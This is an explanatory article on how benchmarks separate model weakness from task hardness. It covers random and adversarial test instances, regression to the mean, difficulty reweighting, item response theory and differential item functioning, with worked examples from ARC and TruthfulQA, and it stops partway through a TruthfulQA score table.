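# Random and adversarial test instances: how benchmarks separate model weakness from task hardness

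## Why benchmarks mix random and adversarial instances

A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each item, called an instance, may be a question, a puzzle, a game level or a task for a robot. A random instance is one that the designer draws from a stated distribution without looking at any model's answers. An adversarial instance is one that somebody wrote, searched for or kept because a particular model fails it. That model is called the reference model or, in some papers, the adversary. Some benchmarks contain both kinds of instances. Models usually do worse on the adversarial ones, and the reason isn't immediately clear.

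Suppose a household robot has to find a named object, such as a mug, in a house it has never entered. It succeeds on 90% of random episodes and on 30% of a second set, which its makers kept because an earlier robot had failed every episode in it. That 60-point gap has at least four possible explanations.

### Four readings of a low score

The task itself may be harder in the second set. Perhaps the earlier robot failed mostly in large houses, where the mug sat in a closed cupboard four rooms from the start. Even a person would take longer to search such a house and give up more often.

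All current robots might instead share a weakness. For example, they might all mistake a glass door for an open passage and spend the episode bumping into it, where a person would reach for the handle. Testing more robots of the same generation won't show whether the robots share a weakness or the task is harder, because every robot's score falls in both cases. Shared difficulty is the part of an instance's difficulty that affects all models of a given ability alike, so it includes both the cupboard and the glass door. To distinguish the two, the makers need to test a person or a robot with a quite different design.

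The weakness may also have been specific to the earlier robot. *BeliefMapNav* (2025) reports that in 37% of one object-finding agent's failures, the target was on another floor, which the agent could not reach because it was bad at recognising stairs and planning a path over them. If a designer built a hard set from that agent's failures, more than a third of the set would test stair navigation, and a robot that navigates stairs well would pass most of that third. A model-specific artefact is a feature of the test set that comes from the model used to build it, not from the task.

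In the invented example, the earlier robot scores zero on the chosen episodes by construction. The 30% that the new robot solves are episodes that were hard for the earlier robot in particular, or that it failed through bad luck. The new robot's failures on the other 70% need a different explanation, unless it inherited the old robot's faults along with its software, which does happen. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that any model similar enough to the reference model should do very badly on such a set, whatever its ability. Transfer is the degree to which instances found against one model are also hard for others, and transfer between two robots from the same manufacturer is weak evidence that the task is hard.

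Finally, some episodes may be faulty. There may be no mug in the house, the only mug may be behind a locked door, or the robot may find a mug that the answer key omits. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered the last problem in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, when they had fourteen general-purpose models steer a simulated robot. The official rule counts a success only if the robot stops within a metre of a marked viewpoint near a labelled object, so stopping in front of an unlabelled chair counts as a failure even when the target is a chair. On one of their three object-finding benchmarks, the human tester scored 71% by that rule and 85% when stopping with the target in view also counted. Because every robot fails an impossible episode, faults like these collect in a hard set.

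The 30% figure is equally consistent with each of these explanations, and a real hard set probably contains some of each. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, recommends reading the logs of failed runs to check whether the agent failed because the task is hard or because it is unfair. He reviews tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where sometimes neither is the cause. In one case GPT-5 kept opening files in nano, an interactive text editor, and getting stuck inside it, which is evidence of a weakness in GPT-5 but tells us little about the task.

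### What the random and the adversarial half each contribute

If the designer drew the episodes at random from a list of combinations of house, starting point and target, the robot's 90% score estimates how often it would succeed over the whole list. With 1,000 independent episodes, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, and with 100 it is about six.

Few benchmarks choose their items at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, treating the items in each as a sample from a much larger set that the designers could have used. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on conveniently available data, which can be unrepresentative of the larger set. They give the example of exams that forbid calculators, which use numbers that keep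 the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

One shortcoming of even a properly random set is that it saturates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest yet observed and can't reliably tell those models apart. By its index, 29 of 60 text benchmarks were highly saturated. Object finding is heading the same way. On one benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, the best model succeeded in 91 of 100 episodes chosen without reference to any model's answers, and the human tester succeeded in 89. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task, but a saturated test no longer helps anyone choose between two robots.

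The other shortcoming is that rare failures seldom turn up in a random sample. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule of thumb that showing a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. If the household robot sets fire to a curtain once in 10,000 episodes, it has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without a fire, but it will start one once thousands of households own the robot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for chatbots, which may give only safe answers in a small trial but still reveal dangerous information among billions of requests.

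Adversarial instances address both problems. They are items that models have already failed, so evaluators don't have to wait for failures to turn up, and scores have room to rise. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), an early benchmark of this type for language understanding, mainly argued the second point, that people could keep writing new items against each new model so the test would keep up with the models.

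Adversarial instances do not represent any stated population, so the robot's 30% is not its success rate in anybody's home. Bowman called absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", because a designer can build a set on which a given model scores zero as long as that model ever makes a mistake. He left open whether the sets can still rank models against each other. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, had doubts about that too. A set selected from a reference model's failures omits the skills that model already has, so a new robot could get worse at opening doors without dropping on the leaderboard if its predecessor opened doors well. A model can also rise by making different mistakes from the reference model's, without making fewer. For similar reasons, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box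 Language Models* (2026) distinguishes red teaming, which tries to provoke a failure, from evaluation over a population of inputs, which measures how common the failure is.

The random half also serves as a control. A robot that misreads the command format, or doesn't know that it must issue a stop command when it reaches the mug, will fail hard and easy episodes alike, and its makers will see this from the easy ones. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reported that evaluations with heavier incidental demands produced lower scores, especially for models with fewer parameters or less training. Bean and colleagues advise testing such incidental skills separately, and an easy set partly does this without an additional test. In a text benchmark from Yoa, Yoon and colleagues' *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku scored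 19% on one hardened set but only 37% on the easy versions, where the older Claude 3 Haiku scored 92%. Something other than the added difficulty lowered its scores, possibly the way it formatted its answers, and without the easy versions this could have been mistaken for poor reasoning.

A test that reports easy and hard instances side by side has a paired design. Ideally, the two sets differ only in the source of difficulty. If a robot's random episodes take place in flats and its adversarial ones in three-storey villas, the gap between its scores reflects the difference in buildings as well as whatever made an earlier robot fail.

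### Four ways to obtain hard instances

The simplest method is to generate a pool of, say, 10,000 episodes, run the reference robot on all of them and keep the ones it fails. Bowman and Dahl use the term "adversarial filtering" for this and for related methods that select instances based on a model's failures. Filtering lets the designer know where the instances came from and report what share of the pool was kept. But it can only find failures on episodes in the pool, so if the generator never produces a glass door, filtering won't reveal that the robot can't handle one.

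People can also write instances while testing them against a live model. A writer composes a question, immediately sees whether the model gets it wrong, and revises the question until it does, usually with some reward for succeeding. In the household example, a tester would hide the mug, watch the robot, and hide the mug better next time. Human writers are not limited to the instances a generator was programmed to produce, so they can find failures that nobody anticipated. However, the designer no longer has a clear idea of what population the instances represent.

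In automated search, a program replaces the writer. It varies an episode and uses the result to choose what to try next. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a search guided by the failures of less trained agents found a crash in a driving simulator in about 200 times fewer episodes than random testing. Their search also recorded how strongly it favoured each starting condition, which most searches do not, so they could weight the episodes to recover an ordinary failure rate.

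A search rewarded for finding failures will select faulty instances as readily as hard ones. Yoa and colleagues had one language model make a problem harder until another failed it, while a third checked each version for errors. When they removed the checker, scores fell, so the benchmark looked harder. But GPT-4o, as a reviewer, approved only 38% of the unchecked problems, compared with 87% of the checked ones.

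The remaining method uses no reference model. Instead, the designer sets a difficulty parameter, such as the distance to the mug or the number of rooms. *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether a model can move to a given viewpoint, grades its tasks by the length of the shortest path and the number of objects visible at the end of it. *RADAR* (2026), a test for robot arms, goes from scenes with one block to scenes with two and three. These instances are hard but not strictly adversarial, since nobody chose them for a model's failures, and they cannot carry an artefact of a reference model. However, they depend on the designer's guess about what is difficult, and people are bad at guessing what machines find difficult. Bercovich notes that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but stall completely in an interactive text interface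 that people find straightforward.

### Instance, scene and base environment

Whichever method the designer uses, many instances usually come from the same few base environments, which are the underlying houses, cities, websites, code repositories or templates. A scene is one configuration or recording within a base environment, such as the house on a day when the mug is on the piano. An instance adds a task to the scene, such as starting at the front door and finding the mug.

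The numbers multiply quickly from one level to the next. Qiu, You and colleagues (2025), in *SD-OVON*, a system that generates object-finding episodes, give the total as

N = k_s × k_v × n_c × k_e

where k_s is the number of scanned environments, k_v the number of rearranged variants of each, n_c the number of object categories and k_e the number of episodes per category. Ten houses with 20 arrangements, 15 kinds of object and two episodes apiece yield 6,000 episodes, and still only ten houses. Published benchmarks have similar proportions. One standard object-finding test has 2,000 episodes in 20 buildings, according to *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026). The 2,500 training kitchens of *RoboCasa365* (2026) combine 50 layouts with 50 styles.

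Papers use the word "scene" for different levels of this hierarchy. In *nuScenes* (2019), a driving dataset, a scene is a 20-second recording, and all 1,000 come from just two cities. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), a scene is a single random draw from a template, which is about the lowest level of the hierarchy. The 23 scenes in *Benchmarking Interaction-Oriented Aerial Mobility Across Heterogeneous Environments* (2026), a drone benchmark, are whole reconstructed sites, each of which supports many routes and targets. The "scene-level split" in *Uranus* (2026), a robot simulator, withholds an entire institution, one of 13 that together contributed 564 scenes.

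A split is the rule that assigns instances to training and test sets, and it can operate at any of these levels. The choice of level matters because a robot tested in a house where it trained may find the mug partly by remembering the floor plan, even if the furniture has been moved. A claim about new houses therefore requires a test in houses excluded from training.

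## What choosing a model's failures does to the scores

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 test items. A model solves each of the 600 easy ones with probability 0.95, each of the 300 medium ones with probability 0.6 and each of the 100 hard ones with probability 0.1. On average it solves 570 + 180 + 10 = 760 items, a score of 76%. If two models, A and B, both have these success rates, a random test would show no difference between them.

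The designer now makes A the reference model and keeps only the items that A failed.

| Level | Items in the pool | Success rate | Items A failed | Of these, B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 0.95 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Medium | 300 | 0.6 | 120 | 72 |
| Hard | 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.76 | 240 | 109.5 |

B scores 109.5 out of 240, or 45.6%. Its score fell by 30 points only because the mix of items changed. Easy items went from 60% of the test to 12.5%, and hard ones from 10% to 37.5%. The calculation assumes that, within each difficulty level, B is no more likely to fail the items A failed than the others.

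A's own score depends on why it failed these 240 items. If it lacks the facts or skills they require, it will fail them every time and score 0%. If each failure was independent chance, A has the same success rates on these items as B and would also score 45.6% on a retest. A leaderboard that listed A at 0% and B at 45.6% would show a large gap between two equally good models.

### Regression to the mean

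A's rise from 0% to 45.6% is an example of regression to the mean. When cases are selected for extreme results on a noisy measurement, those results are partly luck, and the luck doesn't repeat on the next measurement.

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some failures are consistent and others are due to chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), which studies how answers to individual items change when a company replaces one model version with another, ran each item ten times. In each of its three benchmarks, at least 35% of the sampled items had to be ones that at least one of three models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Because of this requirement, the figure isn't typical of all benchmarks, but on items like these a single failed run is weak evidence that the model will fail again.

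The simplest precaution is to select items on one run and score the reference model on a fresh one. Requiring A to fail an item twice before keeping it also removes some, but not all, of the luck. In the example, if A's failures are pure chance, A fails about 130 items twice and would still solve 29% of them on a third run. The remaining set is also harder, because A fails hardly any easy items twice.

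Leaderboards have the same problem in reverse, since the top model is there partly by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the top score was off by 2.38 percentage points, and their statistical correction reduced this error to 0.73. They estimated that the two leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, was 0.9 points too high. The effect is small there because each model's luck averages out over 500 tasks. The error in the example is much larger, at 45.6 points, because the filter keeps or drops each item based on one answer, so luck doesn't average out.

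### Recovering the original score

If the hard set lowers B's score only by changing the mix of difficulties, then undoing the change should bring the score back. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, worked out when this is possible. They write a model's aggregate score as a weighted sum over difficulty levels:

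aggregate score = Σ_h p(h) × s(h)

Here p(h) is the share of items at difficulty h, and s(h) is the model's average score on those items. On A's failures, B's score is 0.125 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 45.6%. Restoring the original shares gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 76%, as expected.

The recovered figure is less precise than a score on the full pool. If the 240 items are independent, its margin of error is about 5.4 points, and it would be wider if some items shared a template or a house. Most of the uncertainty comes from the easy items, which carry 60% of the weight although only 30 of them remain.

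Reweighting works only if selection leaves the mix of items within each difficulty level unchanged. Suppose that A's 120 medium failures are all questions that involve adding days to a date. A always fails these and always solves the other 180 medium items. B always solves the date questions and a third of the others, so both models solve 60% of medium items and still score 76% on the full pool. On A's failures, B solves 28.5 + 120 + 9 items, or 65.6%. Its apparent success rate on medium items is 100%, so reweighting gives 0.57 + 0.3 + 0.01 = 88%, which is 12 points above its actual score of 76%.

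Reweighting can also make B's score too low. If B has inherited A's trouble with dates and fails all 120, it scores 15.6% on the hard set and reweighting gives 58%. In both cases the designer can catch the mistake by checking the medium items in the random set, where B solves 60%, not 100% or 0%.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested recovery on three standard image collections: CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). In their "simple" hard sets, half the images were a random sample and half were the hardest of the remainder. The "balanced" sets were similar, except that the hard half had equal numbers from each class, such as shirts and trousers. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected network on each set, and sorted the test images into five levels of difficulty. They then compared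 the recovered scores with the networks' measured scores on the original mix.

| Images and network | Selection | Score on hard set | Recovered score | Measured on original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | simple | 69.05 | 76.42 | 76.69 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | simple | 26.60 | 33.58 | 33.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | simple | 57.34 | 74.32 | 75.08 |
| MNIST, fully connected | simple | 70.94 | 83.56 | 84.19 |
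| CIFAR-10, convolutional | balanced | 70.51 | 78.17 | 76.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | balanced | 65.41 | 78.75 | 74.97 |

With simple selection, recovery was accurate to within 0.8 points for every combination of images and network. Balancing the classes made recovery less accurate, by almost four points in the last row. The technical appendix, *Further Details on Examining Adversarial Evaluation* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023), gives a likely reason. Shirts make up much of the hardest part of Fashion-MNIST and trousers are mostly easy. Forcing equal numbers of each garment into the hard half therefore changes which garments appear at a given level of difficulty, which is a mild form of the date-question problem.

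The second row also shows why the decomposition is useful when a model has trained on hard items. A fully connected network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored 43.24% on the original mix, while one trained on the simple hard set scored 26.60% on that set's own test. The second network scored 33.84% on the original mix, so about nine points of the drop come from a worse network and about seven from a harder test.

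However, these experiments are an easy test of the theory. They defined each image's difficulty as its average error rate across many earlier systems (1,000 for MNIST, 449 for Fashion-MNIST and 156 for CIFAR-10). Selecting images by that average hardly changes the mix of images within a difficulty level. Keeping the images that one reference model gets wrong might change the mix a great deal, but the experiments did not test this.

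When the hard set comes from filtering a pool, a designer can avoid estimating difficulty by grouping items by whether A solved them. In the date example, B solves 65.6% of the 240 items A failed and 79.3% of the 760 it solved, so B's accuracy on the whole pool is 0.24 × 65.6% + 0.76 × 79.3%, or 76%. This works whatever the items have in common, because the filter keeps every failure and so doesn't change the mix of items among the failures. The designer has to report A's failure rate over the pool and keep a random sample of the items A solved. The method doesn't work for items that people wrote or a program searched for, since there is no pool to sample from.

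### Item response theory

The example simply stated which items were easy and which were hard. With real items somebody has to estimate this, and the usual tool is item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P(model m solves item i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i))

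Here θ_m is the model's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty, both measured in logits. When they are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If A has ability 0, the easy, medium and hard items in the example have difficulties of about −2.9, −0.4 and 2.2.

Because ability and difficulty are on the same scale, the formula also predicts how a model should score on the hard set before anyone tests it there. A model one logit more able than A should score about 85% on the whole pool and 61% on A's failures. In the date example, B scores 65.6% on A's failures, so anyone who saw only the hard set would take B for a considerably stronger model than A.

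A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each item a second number, its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can then receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discrimination.

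Researchers now apply IRT to language models on a large scale. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to analyse 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found varied shortcomings in the benchmarks' measurement quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict performance on the full suite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, recommends related statistical models that estimate item difficulty and divide the variation in scores among its sources. These methods all require a record of which model got which item right, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing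 such records should be mandatory.

### Differential item functioning

In the date example, B does well on one type of item that A does poorly on, but B is no more able than A. Educational testers have a formal test for this situation, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) defines DIF as a difference in the chance of getting an item right between people from two groups who have the same ability. Groups can also score differently because one is better at what the test measures, which Halpin calls "impact" in *Part 2* of a workshop on the subject.

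In the notation of IRT, DIF adds a term for the combination of item and group:

P(model m solves item i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i + δ_ig))

The term δ_ig is zero when the item works alike for both groups. To look for a model-specific artefact, an analyst would put the reference model and its close relatives in the first group and other models in the second. Items with a clearly negative δ for the first group are hard for that family in particular, while items that are equally hard for both groups have a high b.

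*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes two classical ways of finding such items. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure sorts the test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Suppose 80 models score between 70% and 80% overall, and half of them are from A's family. If 8 of the 40 models in the family solve an item and 24 of the other 40 do, the odds of success are 8 to 32 for the family and 24 to 16 for the others, which is six times as high. The procedure combines the ratios from all the bands into one. The second method, a likelihood-ratio test, fits an IRT model twice, once with the same item parameters for both groups and once with separate ones, and checks whether the separate parameters improve the fit by more than chance would explain.

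Both methods need several models in each group, or at least repeated runs, because an analyst with only one answer each from A and B can't tell an artefact from bad luck on a single item. An analyst who suspects date questions can, however, pool all 120 of them.

Analysts also need a measure of ability that doesn't come from the hard set. The filter kept only items that A failed, so an analyst who matched models on their hard-set scores would conclude that A has almost no ability, and none of its failures would look surprising. The random half of a paired design provides this measure. Even in ordinary tests, biased items contaminate the total score used for matching. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) planted DIF in a fifth of the items in simulated exams. In one set of conditions, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure found 87% of the planted items, and 91% with purification,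 which removes suspect items from the matching score and repeats the test.

DIF is common in language-model benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for DIF between languages, rather than between model families, by comparing English items with their translations. It found significant DIF in 48.3% of the items of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 31.8% of those of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For Swahili MMLU, the figure was 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

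Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. They split the models into two halves with no uploader in common and estimated the family effects separately in each. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for effect strength in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. So the effects are real, but one sample of models identifies the affected items only roughly. The effects matter most for close comparisons. Dropping the most affected items reversed 31% to 47% of near-ties between families on four of the five benchmarks, well above the rate for random subsets of the same size, while overall rankings barely moved.

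Zheng and Yang could not find out what the affected items have in common. They had two language models label the content of 250 affected items and 250 matched controls, and no feature reliably separated the two sets. They also caution that the family effects may include real differences in capability that their adjustment missed.

That caution points to a general difficulty with DIF, because its results depend on what counts as ability. If an analyst allows the model to have several abilities, A's trouble with dates becomes a low score on "date arithmetic" and the DIF disappears. *Refining Effect-Size Measures* says that it may be reasonable to keep an item if its secondary trait is part of what the test is meant to measure, and that the item should otherwise be removed. For the object-finding agent that couldn't climb stairs, whether to keep the items that require climbing them depends on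 whether the benchmark is about finding things in a whole house or about recognising them, which a DIF statistic can't determine. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, adds that dropping a flagged item may remove bias but also narrows what the test covers.

It can be hard to tell an artefact from a difference in ability. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter that removes legal multiple-choice questions a model can answer from the options alone. Filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, scored 20.4% on the remaining items. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same items, also from the options alone. The filter may have removed only the clues that Haiku could use, or GPT-5.6 may simply be better at using any clue, which would be impact and not DIF. Models whose options-only answers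 agreed more with Haiku's lost more from the selection, which is some sign of an artefact. But that pattern rests on twelve models, and one of them accounts for most of it.

### Estimating difficulty from the models under test

In AI evaluation, difficulty estimates often come from the same models the benchmark is meant to judge, or from close relatives of them. People who sit an exam usually have no such influence on how hard its questions are rated.

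If the models used to estimate difficulty share a fault, the questions that trigger it will look hard. In the date example, suppose a designer estimates difficulty from ten models, nine of which have A's problem. Their success rate on the date questions is 10%, the same as on the truly hard items, so the designer would mistake a fault of A's family for difficulty shared by all models. Testing more models from A's family would only make this wrong estimate more precise. If most of the models were like B instead, the same questions would look easy.

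Leaderboard data include many such related models. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 openly available models on all 14,042 MMLU items. Item difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. But the 1,000 entries contained only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of base family and size. Two random halves therefore contain the same families in similar proportions, so the correlation shows that the estimates are stable for this population but doesn't rule out a weakness that most of its models share.

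Small panels have the opposite problem, because luck has too much effect on their difficulty labels. Suppose a designer labels an item hard when three models, each with the success rates of A and B, all fail it. If their errors are independent, 73 of the 100 truly hard items get the label, along with 19 medium ones. A fourth model of the same ability will solve about 20% of the items labeled hard, instead of the 10% it would solve of the truly hard ones. This is regression to the mean again, now in the difficulty labels. If the model under test was one of the three, its own unlucky failures also helped determine which items were labeled hard, and therefore which of its failures are excused in the scoring.

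Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested item response theory (IRT) in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Standard IRT software is designed for a modest number of questions and many test-takers whose abilities roughly follow a bell curve, whereas AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and few models, whose abilities cluster. Classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and faster methods could give unreliable estimates of question characteristics and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were far from a bell curve.

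On MMLU, the text of a question is a poor substitute for models' results in estimating its difficulty. Paquin and Jain found that a text encoder given each question and its answer options explained only about 13% of the variation in difficulty. The question's subject alone explained about as much.

The practical remedy is to keep the models that choose or rate items separate from the models being scored. Zheng and Yang used half of the models to choose items and scored the other half. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues require difficulty estimates to come from models built with techniques that predate the adversarial version of the benchmark, so that the new items can't influence the models that rate them. Both rules prevent a model from affecting its own score, but neither helps if every available model has the same weakness.

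### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

The reweighting argument describes a benchmark by the share of its items at each difficulty level. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general theory. It gives every item a difficulty z between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest), and treats a model's score as the average of its success rate s(z) over the items. Two benchmarks with the same kind of questions can then favour different models only because their items differ in difficulty.

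Their first measure, difficulty distribution mismatch, compares the benchmark with a target distribution that represents what the evaluator cares about. It is the Wasserstein distance between the two, which is the average distance items would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one distribution into the other. If the worked example's easy, medium and hard items sit at 0, 0.5 and 1, the mismatch between A's failures and the original pool is 0.375.

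Sun and colleagues prove that the gap between two models on the benchmark differs from their gap under the target by at most L × mismatch, where L is the steepest rate at which that gap changes with difficulty. Suppose B's lead over a rival changes by at most 10 points per unit of difficulty, where one unit is the full length of the scale. Selecting A's failures can then change that lead by at most 3.75 points. If B leads by more than that under the target, it also leads on the hard set.

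Evaluators often have no particular target in mind. The paper then recommends a uniform target, which weights all parts of the scale equally, and proves that this is the safest choice when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ. But the scale itself comes from the IRT estimates, and stretching one end of it would change which benchmarks count as uniform without changing any question.

By this standard, 10 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined had a mismatch of at least 0.10. Across all 25, the mismatch ranged from 0.036, for a set of 45 tasks on reproducing scientific results, to 0.178, for the school-science set ScienceQA. When the mismatch is high, the average score favours models that are good at the overrepresented difficulties. This isn't a defect if the designer wanted that mix.

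The second measure is the maximum gap, the longest stretch of the difficulty scale without any item. A benchmark may miss an improvement confined to such a stretch. The paper proves that if the improvement covers a range no wider than the maximum gap, no statistical test can be guaranteed to detect it better than guessing would, however often the model repeats the benchmark. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a maximum gap of at least 0.10. Small mathematics competitions had the largest, 0.217 for AMC23 (40 problems) and 0.179 for AIME24 (30 problems), but HumanEval, with 164 programming tasks, also had a gap of 0.165.

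To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items until their estimated difficulty was near the middle of a gap, and people checked the final versions. Adding three such items to a benchmark shortened its three largest gaps by 21–39% in total. Unlike adversarial search, this procedure targets a chosen difficulty, which may be low, and estimates difficulty from a panel of models rather than from one model's failures. For most of the benchmarks, the panel had 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts at each item. The estimates remained stable when the researchers left out any one model, but this check would not reveal a fault that all 12 share.

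Both measures use only the difficulty of items, so they treat items of equal difficulty as interchangeable. That assumption failed in the date example. If the designer reweights A's failures to the original mix of 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the mismatch with the pool drops to zero, but B still scores 88% instead of 76%.

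## Benchmarks that report easy and hard subsets

To work out why a model does badly on items that a reference model failed, an analyst also needs that model's results on easier items of the same kind. ARC, TruthfulQA and POPE, published between 2018 and 2023, each report an easier subset alongside a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and HealthBench Hard are more recent and more difficult, but their easier counterparts are either missing or hard to compare.

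### ARC: questions that two simple programs missed

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams, for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, sorted them with two programs that do no reasoning. One is a search engine. It combines the question with each answer option in turn, looks for a matching sentence in 280 gigabytes of web text, and picks the option with the best match. The other picks the option whose words most often appear near the question's words, measured by pointwise mutual information:

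PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that phrases x and y occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) × p(y) is what that probability would be if the phrases occurred independently.

The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong form the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 form the Easy Set. Both programs correctly answer that a barometer measures pressure, because that statement appears many times in the web text. Both fail a question about which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but in the web text "mineral" occurs unusually often near wrong options such as "hardness".

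| System | Challenge | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Web search (used for selection) | 1.0% | 74.5% |
| Word co-occurrence (used for selection) | 2.0% | 77.8% |
| Same search method, different text collection | 20.3% | 62.6% |
| DecompAttn (neural) | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| BiDAF (neural) | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| TableILP (uses tables of facts) | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| DGEM (neural) | 27.1% | 59.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

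The two selection programs score slightly above zero on the Challenge Set because they sometimes tie between options and get partial credit.

The third row shows how much of the gap comes from the selection itself. When Clark and colleagues reran the search program on a collection of 14 million science sentences, its score on the whole test set hardly changed, from 50.2% to 48.6%. But its Challenge score rose by 19 points and its Easy score fell by 12, because the sorting had depended on which answers happened to be in the first collection. This is regression to the mean, with the choice of text collection as the source of chance variation.

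Even so, 20.3% is below guessing, and none of the systems in the table did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. Questions that were hard for two crude programs were also hard for more sophisticated ones, but the systems are not independent. Clark and colleagues point out that nearly all of the others start with a similar search and then process the sentences it returns, so they have little to process if the search finds nothing useful. TableILP does not retrieve sentences, and its scores on the easy and challenge questions differed by only nine points, but its knowledge was so limited that it answered barely a third of the easy questions correctly.

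An informal check by Clark and colleagues suggested that the science collection mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of Challenge questions. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) also found that the collection often contains enough supporting text, although simple searches return irrelevant sentences. The Challenge Set was therefore hard in 2018 partly because most systems of the time were poor at finding the relevant text. The questions' grade levels support this conclusion, since they are distributed similarly in the two sets, with 41% of each set coming from the eighth grade. Grade is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because every grade's exam mixes easy and hard questions.

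### TruthfulQA: one part filtered against GPT-3

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly over several random samples, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing these on the model.

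The paper's main results combine the two parts, but an appendix gives each model's score on all 817 questions and on the unfiltered ones, so the filtered score can be calculated. The scores below are average truth ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, where "I have no comment" counts as true.

| Model | Filtered | Unfiltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (reference model) | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 22 | 26 | 4 |
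| GPT-3 1.3B | 30 | 32 | 1 |
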